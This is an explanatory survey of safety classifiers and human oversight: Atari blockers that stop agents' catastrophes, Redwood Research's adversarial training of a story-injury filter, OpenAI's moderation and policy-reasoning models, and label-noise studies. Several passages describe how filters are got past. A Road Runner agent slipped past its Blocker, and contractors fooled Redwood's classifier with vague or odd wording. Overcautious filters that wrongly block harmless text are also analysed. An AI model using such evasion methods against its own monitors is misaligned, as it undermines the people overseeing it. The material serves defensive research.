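The Blocker for Pong had learned from one agent's play, and the researchers tested it on others. These included agents with different network designs, one that used a different learning algorithm, and one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. The Blocker stopped every attempted catastrophe, and the agents still mastered the game.

Evans's slides, *Learning Human Preferences Safely and Efficiently*, examine what this Blocker had learned. The overseer had always stepped in before the paddle got very close to the zone, so the training data contained no frames from there. When the researchers showed the Blocker such frames, it correctly blocked every downward move. It also blocked most upward moves, which was unnecessary because they would have taken the paddle to safety. Because of this caution, the blocked agent scored slightly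 lower than one that was penalized but not blocked, but the penalized agent caused hundreds of catastrophes while learning.

Pong was easier because the danger depended on little more than the paddle's height and the direction of its next move. The paddle could enter the zone only from the few positions just above it, and the overseer had labelled many examples there. In Road Runner, the bird could die in many places, and the early training data covered only some of them.

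Pong and Road Runner also gave the agents different incentives. Pong awards no points for entering the zone, so an ordinary agent would have gained nothing from a gap in the Blocker. The agent trained to seek catastrophes is a harder test, but it learned to do this in a modified game where it could enter the zone freely, so that training gave it no practice at getting past a Blocker. The Road Runner agent, by contrast, had millions of frames of practice and earned points whenever it got past.

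### The cost of human labels

Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time $C$ with a simple formula:

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

Here $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs to judge one frame, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs to learn from, and $\rho$ is the number of frames the person sees for each catastrophe. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166, which gives about 4.4 hours.

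The value of $\rho$ was low because a new agent often heads for the forbidden zone. After 200,000 frames the agent had learned to avoid it, and $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. Starting with such an agent, the researchers would have needed 110 days without a break to collect the same 120 examples. Chatbots have this problem from the start, because their developers train them to behave well before anyone adds a filter. If one response in a thousand is harmful, reviewers have to judge about 120,000 random responses to find 120 harmful ones. Even then, 120 examples were enough in Pong only because its catastrophe was simple.

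Harder games would take more of the overseer's time because some dangers appear late. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores many rooms and can die by walking off a ledge. The researchers thought an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges, and that a person would need at least a year to watch them. At Pong's 0.8 seconds per frame, it would take about two and a half years without a break.

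The method saved labour in the simpler games. In a short conference version of *Trial without Error* that leaves out Road Runner, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2018) report that labelling about 40,000 frames of Space Invaders took four hours. They estimate that overseeing all five million training frames would take 125 hours, but at that rate it would take 500, because 125 is the number of four-hour sessions.

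### Proposed remedies and later attempts

Several remedies in the 2017 paper reduce a term in the formula. A more efficient Blocker would need fewer catastrophes to learn from, and explanations of why an action is catastrophic might help it learn. An agent that sought out catastrophes early, perhaps in a simulation, would lower $\rho$. Making the agent learn faster could backfire, because it would soon stop producing the catastrophes that the Blocker needs as training examples.

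Another proposal is to call the person back only when the agent approaches danger or enters unfamiliar territory, such as a new room in Montezuma's Revenge. The program that decides when to call must then catch every new kind of catastrophe, or at least block it until a person has judged it. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders suggested that the scheme could be used on chatbots that sometimes write offensive replies. He also warned that the classifier may not be able to replace the person completely where new situations arise late in training.

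*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) supports the warning with a proof that, in the worst case, an agent must either keep asking a mentor for help or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The agent can ask less and less often, with little added risk, if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a learnable class and what is safe in one situation is usually safe in similar ones. Pong's forbidden zone fits these conditions well.

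Attempts to improve the Blocker have partly succeeded. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues, 2019) collected the Blocker's training data from an agent that planned ahead with a learned model of its surroundings. The method was tested in a small grid world where entering water was a catastrophe. With 1,000 labelled steps, the Blocker caught every catastrophic action in a held-out test, but the agent still entered the water 22 times during training. An agent that had a Blocker but no planning stage entered it 157 times.

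In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained an ensemble of four Blockers, each with different random starting settings and a different data order. Disagreement among them indicates uncertainty. Before each action, the system predicts the next few steps and the Blockers score them. If the average score for any step exceeds the threshold, a planning program chooses a safer action. People oversaw each of five simulated tasks for three to five hours. In one, the agent steered a puck around a forbidden area. The 2017 scheme worked when the puck could stop at once but failed when it needed several steps to brake. The new system almost eliminated catastrophes in both versions.

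This result supports looking ahead more than the ensemble, because Xu and colleagues gave both schemes the same Blockers. Their blocking rule uses only the average score, so disagreement among the Blockers can make a block less likely. With their threshold of 0.96 for the puck, three scores of 0.99 and one of 0.5 average 0.87, and the action goes ahead. A more cautious system would call a person when the Blockers disagree, but disagreement isn't always a useful guide to what people should label. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) found that using disagreement to choose clips for people to compare worked no better than choosing at random.

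Another weakness of the 2017 scheme is that the Blocker stays fixed while the agent changes. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in robotics with a module that decides when a robot arm needs help and keeps learning as the robot improves. The module regularly withholds help for a short period to see how well the robot manages alone. Across five tasks, people had to intervene 0.77% of the time, compared with 18.84% for an earlier system whose intervention module was fixed before training began. Most of this help was meant to get the task done rather than to prevent disasters, and a person remained ready to override the robot for safety.

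## Redwood Research's filter for violent story endings

In Pong, danger depended on little more than the paddle's height, but a writer can describe the same injury in thousands of ways. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, tried to make a text filter that would almost never fail. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues paired a language model that continues fan fiction with a classifier meant to block any continuation in which someone gets hurt.

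The researchers used injuries in stories, which do no real harm, as a stand-in for catastrophes because contractors could recognize them without special training and because a simple task would let the researchers aim for very low failure rates. They relied on adversarial training, which means searching for examples that a model gets wrong and then training it on them. Redwood paid people to look for gaps, whereas in Road Runner the agent found the Blocker's gap by itself.

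### How contractors labelled the stories

The language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, called the completion. If the classifier scored the completion above the threshold, the system discarded it and had the model write another, stopping after 100 attempts. So when the classifier wrongly blocked a completion, the reader usually got a different sentence, whereas a chatbot's user would often get a refusal.

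Contractors labelled each completion as injurious, not injurious or "unsure". A completion counted as injurious if it described an injury at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, an illness or a death, or if it showed that an earlier injury was worse than it had seemed. More than 100 contractors labelled completions, but 25 of them supplied over 95% of the labels, so the classifier mostly learned the judgement of a small group.

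The researchers collected only one label for 89% of the training data. When several people labelled a completion and disagreed, the researchers used a staff member's answer if there was one, and otherwise the most common answer. They resolved ties in favour of the more severe label and counted "unsure" as injurious in training. They chose these rules to push errors towards blocking.

The main test set held 100,033 completions. Two people labelled each one, and a third settled disagreements. The first two disagreed on 391 completions, which is 0.39% of the test set but equal to 16% of the number of injurious completions (2,447). On examples written to fool the classifier, labellers disagreed 10.2% of the time.

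The contractors judged completions before any filtering, so the labels included completions that a filter would have blocked. One set of labels was therefore enough to test four classifiers at any threshold, including more lenient ones.

### A threshold set by the quality of the writing

Ziegler and colleagues chose the filter's threshold by testing how strict it could be before the stories got noticeably worse, rather than by weighting each kind of error. Contractors compared pairs of unfiltered completions and picked the better one, and the researchers used these choices to simulate the filter at many thresholds. A score of 50% would mean that people liked filtered and unfiltered completions equally. The researchers took the lowest threshold at which the bottom of the score's 95% confidence interval stayed above 48%.

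The resulting thresholds were between 0.17% and 0.21%, so the filter blocked even completions that the classifier scored as 99.7% likely to be harmless. By the cost formula, a threshold of 0.18% would suit an operator who thought a miss was about 550 times as bad as a wrongful block. That figure is rough because the scores were not accurate probabilities.

At this strict setting, the classifier trained only on ordinary stories blocked 25.5% of the harmless completions in the test set, or about 24,900, along with 2,445 injurious ones. About 91% of its blocks were therefore wrong. Readers hardly noticed, because a story can continue in many equally good ways. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Ziegler agreed that such caution would probably be a bigger problem in a task with less freedom. Someone who asks a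 chatbot for the safe dose of a medicine needs one particular answer, and generating another response won't help if the classifier blocks every answer on the topic.

Rejections were also concentrated on certain prompts, which the average does not show. The classifiers rejected about a quarter of randomly chosen completions, but 50–60% of those that the model proposed while the filter was running. The second figure is higher because the model tries again after each rejection, so difficult prompts account for many of the proposals. For 13 of 5,000 prompts, the final classifier accepted none of the 100 attempts. The quality test counted each of these prompts as a loss, but 13 losses barely change an average over 5,000 prompts.

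### How often injuries got through

| | No filter | Filter trained on ordinary stories | Filter after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of injurious output | 2.4% | 0.003% | 0.002% |
| Injurious test completions missed | | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless test completions blocked | | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Preference for filtered output (50% = no loss) | | 49.3% | 49.4% |
| Time to find a failure with software aids | | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
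| Time to find a failure without them | | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

Training on ordinary labelled data and setting a very low threshold let the filter cut injuries about 800-fold before anyone had added an adversarial example.

The estimates in the top row take account of the repeated attempts. If the classifier accepts only 5% of the completions for a violent scene, the system needs about 20 attempts on average, and each attempt is another chance to let an injury through. The researchers estimated the acceptance rate $a_i$ for each prompt by generating 100 more completions, then gave the prompt a weight of $w_i = 1/a_i$. With $y_i = 1$ for an injurious completion and $y_i = 0$ for a harmless one, the failure rate over the set $A$ of accepted completions is

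$$\hat{F} = \frac{\sum_{i \in A} w_i\, y_i}{\sum_{i \in A} w_i}$$

The weights made little difference for the first classifier. Its two misses among roughly 72,700 accepted completions give an unweighted rate of 0.0028%, and the weighted estimate is 0.0030%. But one more miss, on a prompt with a weight of 100, would have raised the weighted estimate to about 0.1%. Ziegler and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 0.007% and warn that the true uncertainty is probably larger, since the sample may have missed a few failures on heavily weighted prompts.

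Label noise also matters at this level. When the researchers reread the final classifier's two misses, they found both debatable. In one, a character remarks that another "didn't look so good" the last time they met, which could mean that he was injured, ill or drunk. If the labellers had read both sentences differently, the classifier would have had a perfect score. Because of a miscommunication with the labelling company, the test also had no "unsure" option, so labellers had to answer yes or no on cases like these.

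Both classifiers missed two completions, so the change from 0.003% to 0.002% is no evidence that adversarial training helped on ordinary stories. Measuring such small differences by random sampling requires a lot of labelling. At a rate of 0.003%, it takes about a million labelled outputs to find 30 failures.

The test stories were also narrower than the researchers had intended. They had trained the story generator on the first files in an alphabetical list, which included a lot of fiction about Alex Rider, a teenage spy. Ziegler conceded to AXRP that the test may have measured how well the classifier recognized the injuries typical of spy stories.

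### Which completions should people label?

The model could write far more completions than people could read. Before the paper appeared, members of the project and outside readers argued about which ones to label. One side preferred completions that score just below the filter's threshold. Suppose the filter blocks everything above 1%, so that only completions below 1% can become failures. If the scores are accurate, completions at 0.9% are injurious nine times as often as those at 0.1%. Raising an injurious completion's score from 0.9% to 1.1% prevents a failure, whereas raising another's from 50% to 100% has no effect because the filter already blocks it.

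The other side wanted labels for completions scored near 50%. The score expresses the classifier's uncertainty about whether a completion is injurious, not how violent the text is, so labels are most informative near 50%. A label there provides one bit of information on average, while a label at 1% provides 0.08 bits, because the answer is the expected one 99 times out of 100. What the classifier learns from the hard cases may also help it judge the completions that get through, and finding out which hard cases are harmless reduces wrongful blocks.

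The disagreement is about how widely a label affects the classifier's scores. If retraining only slightly shifts the scores of similar completions, people should label examples near the threshold, where a small shift can change a decision. But if a label makes the classifier better at recognising injuries in general, an informative example is useful even when its own score is far from the threshold. An operator might reasonably start with the uncertain cases, while the classifier still has much to learn, and move towards the threshold later. A company faces the same choice when it picks live traffic to label.

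Redwood didn't publish a direct comparison, but Ziegler and colleagues ran a related test. Cross-entropy loss falls by $\ln 2$ whenever an injurious example's score doubles, whether from 1% to 2% or from 50% to 100%. The researchers wrote loss functions that put more weight on changes near the threshold, but the resulting classifiers behaved much like the original ones. This suggests that concentrating on the threshold gains little, although the test changed only how the classifier used existing labels, not which labels people collected.

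The team also tried labelling completions on which several classifiers disagreed. Ziegler told AXRP that this gave the same result with fewer labels, but the improvement was too small to include in the paper. In their Atari work, Ibarz and colleagues had found that choosing by disagreement was no better than choosing at random.

None of these rules reliably finds mistakes the classifier makes with high confidence. If it gives a completion with a fatal fall a score of 0.01%, that score is far from 50% and far below a threshold of 1%, so someone has to search for the mistake deliberately.

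### Paying people to find failures

Contractors first wrote their own stories, checking the classifier's score as they went, and produced 1,492 training examples. GPT-3, a language model, then reworded such stories to produce another 12,514. In the last round, contractors added 4,904 examples by editing existing violent passages with software that suggested changes and showed which words affected the score most.

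Labellers checked every example and found that many didn't describe an injury. They marked 46% of the handwritten examples, 21% of the reworded ones and 62% of the last group as injurious. The researchers kept the harmless ones in the training data with their correct labels. Including them may help explain why the search for missed injuries didn't make the classifier block more ordinary sentences.

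The researchers trained each of the four classifiers on 166,210 examples. When they added adversarial examples, they removed the same number of ordinary ones, so any improvement came from the kind of data rather than the amount.

In the final version of the paper, Ziegler and colleagues timed contractors as they attacked the classifiers. Adversarial training raised the time needed to find a failure from 13 to 26 minutes with the software, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The software made contractors less than twice as fast in this comparison. An earlier version of the paper had reported a tenfold gain, based on a smaller, informal trial with one contractor.

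Doubling the time from 13 to 26 minutes is a real improvement, but 26 minutes is still not much of an obstacle. Raising 13 minutes to about nine days would take ten doublings, and later doublings would probably be harder to achieve than the first.

The researchers relied on people because no program could determine with certainty whether an edited story still described an injury. A model that could do so would itself be a better filter. Ziegler later told AXRP that the team had taken this argument too far, since a model can still usefully propose doubtful cases for people to label. The team did try rewarding a language model for stories that two classifiers scored very differently, but the model often produced harmless text that one classifier wrongly flagged, and its stories became repetitive.

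During the search, contractors could also submit a story for training once its score fell below 5%, a more lenient cut-off than the finished filter's thresholds of around 0.2%. This produced more examples, but the finished filter would already have blocked some of them. Contractors could also write sentences that the story model would hardly ever produce. Ziegler and colleagues allowed this because a future AI system might deliberately look for gaps in its filter. It also made the new training data unlike ordinary completions, so it is not surprising that performance on those stayed the same.

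### Redwood's second look at the results

In September 2022, Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* withdrew much of the optimism of the team's first report from a few months earlier. The team had wanted a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell, and had fallen "well short" of that goal. Adversarial training had not reduced failures on random stories or eliminated blatant failures. The team regretted giving a misleading impression of its success.

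A researcher later spent about 40 minutes with the software and found a completion in which a man's eyes explode and he dies at once. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious, low enough to get through. Contractors had seldom found anything so obvious. They had to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the story, and the easiest way was to make the injury vague. A typical example only hints that a character cut someone's throat the day before. The training data therefore filled up with borderline cases and included few blatant injuries disguised by odd wording.

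Redwood Research also found that the classifier had barely learned from the contractors' rewrites. At a 50% threshold, it classified more than 99% of such rewrites as harmless, although people had labelled most of them injurious. It could still block many of them in use, where the threshold was about 0.2%. The team suspected that the classifier had learned to recognize the contractors' style and score it slightly higher, without getting better at detecting injuries. If so, the doubled search time partly reflects how well the classifier recognized one group's style, and it might drop if different people attacked the filter or the same people changed their approach.

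The feedback loop was too slow to prevent this. The researchers updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the editing software, so contractors could repeat a trick that worked. The team later recommended running many small rounds and retraining after each, to force contractors to try something new, and rewarding them for finding the most blatant failures. Ziegler told AXRP that he would have trained against a broader definition of injury than the one used for testing, to leave a safety margin.

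The classifier's size may also have mattered. It had 304 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and the team thought it was too small to learn much from a few thousand adversarial examples. FAR AI's *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024) gives this explanation some support. It found that larger models gained clearly more robustness when trained on adversarial examples, but little when trained only on clean data. A larger classifier would therefore probably have learned more from Redwood's examples, though size alone might not have helped.

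The team didn't regard the project as proof that adversarial training fails, because its own choices could explain the weak results. The project more firmly shows that a low error rate on familiar data is very little evidence of how a filter will perform against people who try to get past it. With the final filter, someone reading random completions would find an injury about once in 45,000 sentences, but a contractor with the right software could produce one in 26 minutes. The error rate is good evidence only about users who don't try to get past the filter, and only while they keep asking for similar things. Redwood's classifiers were indistinguishable on its ordinary test, although one took twice as long to fool as another.

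## OpenAI's moderation classifier and the quality of its labels

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI kept retraining its moderation classifier on samples of live traffic. OpenAI did this because its customers could send any kind of text, whereas Redwood's filter only had to handle fan fiction. The classifier scores both users' prompts and models' responses, and outside developers can send it text through OpenAI's Moderation service. It returns only scores, and each developer decides what to block.

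### Defining the categories

The classifier gives every text eight scores. Five cover broad categories (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment), and the other three cover sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and extremely graphic violence. The definitions also list what labellers should accept, such as sex education or hate speech that someone quotes to comment on it. According to Markov and colleagues, such fine divisions can greatly reduce disagreement among labellers.

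A classifier's measured quality depends on whose definitions were used to label the test data. OpenAI's classifier outperformed Perspective, Google's toxicity scorer, in every category they shared when the texts were labeled using OpenAI's definitions. But Perspective did better in four of five categories on comments labeled using the definitions of its maker, Jigsaw.

### Choosing which traffic to label

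Harmful texts were so rare that reading randomly chosen texts would have wasted most of the labellers' time. In a sample of user prompts, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats.

OpenAI therefore used active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose the examples that people label next. The company drew a large random sample of traffic, masked personal information and scored every text. It then picked some texts at random, which kept part of the training data typical of real traffic; some that scored above a threshold in a category, which were likely to be harmful; and some that scored close to 0.5, which the classifier was least sure about. Finally, it used information attached to the texts to even out the selection, so that a source with 100 times as many texts as another had only about ten times as many selected.

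Markov and colleagues compared this selection method with purely random sampling. Both versions began with 6,000 labelled public texts and went through three rounds. In each round, the current classifier scored 500,000 texts from live traffic, and people labelled about 2,000 of them.

| Category | Share of random texts | Share of texts chosen by active learning | Expected number in 2,000 chosen texts |
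|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 511 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 198 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 37 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 13 |

A random batch of 2,000 texts would contain about two on self-harm and probably no hateful threats. Across the eight categories, active learning yielded 10 to 22 times as many harmful texts as random sampling, and it improved the classifier more in every category.

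People labelled the chosen texts regardless of their scores, so a wrongly flagged kind of text kept getting new labels, unlike the topic in the earlier example that 20 unlucky labels blocked for good. Like Redwood's selection methods, OpenAI's loop is bad at finding harmful texts that the classifier confidently scores as safe. A text on self-harm with a score of 0.01 can enter the training data only if it is chosen at random. If one self-harm text in ten were like this, labellers would find one in about 11,000 random texts. At 2,000 labels a round, that would take five or six rounds even if every text were chosen at random.

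Active learning also distorts the scores. About 40% of the texts chosen this way were harmful in some way, against 3.4% of random ones. By Elkan's correction, a score of 0.5 from a classifier trained only on the chosen texts would mean about a 5% chance of harm in ordinary traffic. That figure is unreliable because active learning also favours harmless texts that look suspicious, and the correction can't account for this. An operator should set the threshold on a random sample.

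### Checking the labellers and their labels

Outside contractors labelled the texts, and OpenAI's auditors checked their work. The two groups regularly discussed cases they disagreed on, and OpenAI added clearer definitions and more examples to the instructions.

The share of labels on which contractor and auditor agree is a poor measure here. A contractor who marked every text as free of self-harm would be right about 99.9% of random texts. For each category, the auditors instead took ten texts that contractors had marked as harmful and ten that the classifier had scored above 50%. They treated their own labels as correct and calculated the contractors' F1 score, which combines precision $P$ with recall $R$, the share of harmful texts caught:

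$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A contractor with a precision of 90% and a recall of 50% would get an F1 score of 64%, so missing a lot of harm lowers the score even when precision is high. But the auditors looked for missed harm only among texts that the classifier had scored highly, so neither group of ten would include harm that both the contractor and the classifier overlooked.

OpenAI also searched its existing training data for wrong labels. It split the data in half, trained a model on each half, and used each model to score the other half. Auditors then checked a random sample of the texts where the model and the label disagreed. If more than 30% of the labels they checked were wrong, people relabelled all the disputed texts.

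This is better than the check in the Atari experiment, which compared the Blocker's decisions with labels it had already learned from, because a model can't memorize a wrong label it never saw. But if contractors reject the same harmless phrase throughout the data, both models learn the error from their halves, and the check shows no disagreement.

### Synthetic examples against false positives

An early version of the classifier scored the words "black women" as hateful with high confidence. Another scored "all immigrants" as hateful, possibly because 17 of the 21 training examples with that phrase were hateful. To find such shortcuts, the researchers deleted words from training texts as long as the score stayed above 0.8. This cut the average text from 722 characters to 16. About 97% of the remaining fragments really were unsafe, but the rest revealed errors, such as full stops raising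 the score. Human testers found that a hash sign raised the hate score, probably because many of the hateful examples were tweets.

The researchers wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled in the subject with either a group of people, to make a hateful example, or an object such as "black blanket", to make a harmless one. These examples train the classifier not to label a sentence hateful just because it contains the word "black". But this template alone can't train it to label a neutral sentence about black women as harmless, because every example about people is an insult.

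Markov and colleagues measured the effect on live traffic using the area under the precision-recall curve. This area summarizes precision at all levels of recall and equals 1 for a perfect classifier.

| Category | About 90,000 public examples | With 69,000 synthetic examples added | With 60,000 examples from live traffic also added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
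| Extremely graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

The synthetic examples clearly helped the classifier detect hate, but labelled traffic helped much more. Public texts were usually shorter than OpenAI's traffic and often came from Wikipedia or Twitter, so a classifier trained on them faced a large distribution shift. A training method that made public texts and live traffic harder to tell apart raised the self-harm figure from 0.063 to 0.281 without any labels from live traffic. Once labelled traffic was available, the method added only 0.011.

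Adding unchecked synthetic data also made the classifier worse. The researchers generated twice as many texts as they had labelled examples and assumed that each was harmful or harmless according to what they had asked the generating model to write. Even with the checked examples, words such as "gay" could still raise the hate score.

### When the definitions change

Suppose an operator decides that graphic violence is acceptable in fiction. Many old labels on violent stories are now wrong, even though the labellers followed their instructions. The operator has to find those stories, have people relabel them and retrain the classifier.

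OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two downloadable models that take a written policy along with the text to be judged, reason about how the policy applies, and then give a verdict. A traditional classifier has to learn the policy from labelled examples. With gpt-oss-safeguard, a developer who wants to allow violence in fiction can rewrite the policy and use it immediately.

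OpenAI first developed the method for an internal system called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. The system still depends on human labels, but it learns from them how to apply a policy rather than learning one fixed policy. When OpenAI launches a new model, it often starts with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. In some recent launches, this reasoning took up to 16% of total computing power.

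Changing a policy quickly doesn't guarantee that the model will apply it well. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which a model had to classify each text correctly under several policies at once. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model was right under every policy for 46.3% of the texts, and Safety Reasoner for 52.2%. One error on any policy counts as a failure, so a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies, with independent errors, would get all five right only 47% of the time. On the test set that Markov and colleagues had published, the larger model had an F1 score of 82.9%. For that test, OpenAI had to adapt one of its policies because the definition had changed since 2022. An operator who rewrites a policy needs new labels to find out whether the new wording works.

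OpenAI also still uses trained classifiers. It acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, and that reasoning is slow and expensive. For biology and self-harm, it uses small classifiers to find conversations on the topic and passes only those to Safety Reasoner. A conversation that the small classifier misses never reaches Safety Reasoner, so rewriting the policy won't help catch it.

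Reasoning may add little when the definition stays fixed. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained the same small language model with and without written reasoning on 127,465 examples. The average F1 score was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without it. When Na had an existing reasoning model write its reasoning again, the verdict changed for only about 5% of texts. These models had learned a fixed set of labels, so the experiment doesn't test the main use of OpenAI's method, applying a policy the model hasn't seen before.

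### How many safety labels are wrong?

Many developers train classifiers on public safety datasets, which contain a fair number of wrong labels. *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used an algorithm to search 11 such datasets and estimated that 6.16% of the labels were wrong on average. In one example, a chatbot had replied that nobody can legally hack Amazon to get free books, but the dataset labeled the exchange unsafe.

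The algorithm assumes that very similar texts should have the same label. It estimates how many labels are wrong from how often neighbouring texts have different labels, then picks out about that many, starting with those that fit their neighbours worst. People didn't check all of its corrections, so some of the labels it changed may have been right.

The two highest error rates, 15.1% and 12.4%, are probably due largely to how the researchers prepared the data. Both came from Anthropic datasets. In the first, people had compared two conversations and marked the less harmful one. The researchers split up the pairs and treated the less harmful conversation as harmless, even if both were harmful. When they kept the pairs together, the algorithm found errors in only 5.4% of them. In the second dataset, they cut long conversations into single exchanges and gave each exchange the label of the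 whole conversation, so a chatbot's question about what the user needed help with counted as harmful. The other nine datasets had an average error rate of about 4.5%.

Correcting the labels improved the classifiers. On BeaverTails, a large set of chatbot conversations, a small language model's accuracy rose from 88.4% to 92.1%, but this overstates the improvement because the researchers had also corrected the test labels. On test conversations where the original and corrected labels agreed, accuracy rose by only 0.4 percentage points, although this test left out the disputed cases. The gain was larger for rare kinds of harm. On news comments where the original and corrected labels agreed, the F1 score for recognizing threats rose from 38 to 51.

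Zhu and colleagues estimate that collecting ten human judgements per label would cost about two million dollars for one dataset of two million comments with seven labels each. Their algorithm is far cheaper, but it has the same weakness as OpenAI's split-and-compare check. If labellers make the same mistake on every similar text, the labels match and the algorithm doesn't detect the error.

### Why random errors do less damage than systematic ones

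Suppose a classifier learns from 400 labelled replies. Half are harmless recipes and half are instructions for attacking someone. The labellers get 40 wrong, either at random or by rejecting recipes that explain how to debone meat.

| Kind of reply | Number of replies | Reject labels with random errors | Reject labels with systematic errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes that mention deboning | 50 | 5 | 40 |
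| Other recipes | 150 | 15 | 0 |
| Instructions for an attack | 200 | 180 | 200 |

If the errors are random, the classifier learns that labellers reject about 10% of recipes and 90% of attack instructions. At a threshold of 0.5, it still allows every recipe and blocks every attack. If they are systematic, it learns that labellers reject 80% of deboning recipes, so it blocks all of them, including those with correct labels. Ten times as many labels would make it more confident in this mistake. A test set from the same labellers would contain the same mistake, so the classifier would appear to be right.

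Random errors cancel out only when there are enough examples. If each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least half of 50 labels are wrong is about one in a trillion. With only five labels, the chance that most are wrong is nearly 1%. An operator with a thousand rare kinds of harmless reply, each with five labels, would therefore wrongly block about nine of those kinds.

Na tested how random label errors affect a classifier by training LeanGuard, which has 395 million parameters, on increasingly corrupted labels. Its F1 score was 83.0 when trained on the original labels, 82.2 with 10% of them flipped at random, 81.5 with 20% and 80.6 with 30%, a loss of about 0.8 points for each 10% flipped. A different model with 220 million parameters lost almost twice as much. Na reports one training run for each noise level and tested only random errors, so the results provide little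 evidence about errors that follow a pattern.

Random noise is also more harmful at low thresholds than Na's F1 scores suggest. If the true probability of a correct reject label is $p$ and each label flips with probability $\eta$, a classifier with plenty of data will learn

$$\tilde{p} = \eta + (1-2\eta)\,p$$

Randomly flipping labels leaves a probability of 50% unchanged, so decisions at that threshold don't change. But if 10% of labels flip, a response that is certainly harmless gets a score of 10%. At Redwood's threshold of about 0.2%, the classifier would block everything. Raising the threshold to 10.16% would correct this in theory, but the classifier would then have to distinguish 10% from 10.16%, which takes far more data.

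### Vague instructions

Careless labellers, such as people who approve requests without reading them, can introduce systematic errors, but so can careful labellers with vague instructions. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) warn that annotators without precise rules may rely on their personal biases, and that a model trained on their choices can become overcautious or judgemental. In one of their experiments at OpenAI, some annotators preferred replies about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is little use to someone in another country. The annotators were probably trying to help, and a search for inconsistent labels might not have caught the problem.

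A blocking classifier can learn the same caution as the response-writing model that Mu and colleagues were training. If the instructions don't cover questions about medicine doses, a labeller may reject an answer to be safe. If most labellers do this, the classifier will block such answers even when they are harmless.

To solve this, the researchers divided the policy into narrow questions, such as whether a reply contains an apology or criticizes the user, and had a language model answer them. They labelled only 518 replies themselves to tune these questions. The resulting chatbot scored 97.1 on a measure that combines safety with usefulness, compared with 91.7 for one trained on ordinary human feedback. The largest grading model they tested answered 93.6% of the questions correctly and the smallest only 43.8%, which is worse than guessing between yes and no.

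### When models do the labelling

Language models are also replacing people as labellers and correcting old labels. *Protect* (2025), a paper on classifiers for businesses, used a larger model to review the labels in publicly available safety datasets and explain each decision. The researchers checked samples of the changes it proposed, which can catch bad corrections but won't reveal wrong labels that the model left unchanged.

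Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared seven language models with human raters on news comments, using 1.25 million comments for the main analysis and a 5% sample for most of the models. A comment counted as toxic if at least half of its raters said so, which was true of 7.6%. Agreement by chance is very high when so few comments are toxic, so Yue and Vance used Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

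Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. One human rater had a kappa of 0.43 with the majority of the others. If that rater and the majority each called 7.6% of comments toxic, they would agree on 92% of comments, but the rater would flag fewer than half of the comments the majority flagged. The language models agreed less, with kappas between 0.10 and 0.33.

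All seven models were also more likely to flag a harmless comment if it contained the word "you", a pattern that was much weaker in people. Claude Haiku 5.5, from Anthropic, flagged 12% of harmless comments without "you" or a related word and 51% of those with four or more. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%. Haiku called a recommendation to read an "awesome article" toxic when it contained "you", but not when it contained "they". Because the models share this error, a majority vote among them could keep it.

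This error was large enough to create a false trend. Deeper replies in a discussion contain "you" more often, so Haiku's labels showed toxicity rising by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, while the human raters' labels showed it falling by 0.12. Yue and Vance prove that if a labeller flags toxic comments more often than harmless ones, errors unrelated to a comment's depth in the discussion will, on average, only make the true trend look weaker. To create or reverse a trend, the errors have to vary with depth, as the errors about "you" did.

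Changing the prompt didn't solve the problem. Telling Haiku that addressing someone isn't toxic in itself made the false trend steeper. Showing it eight comments with the raters' labels increased its kappa from 0.25 to 0.27 but also made the trend steeper. An operator who chose the prompt with the best overall agreement would have chosen one with a worse systematic error.

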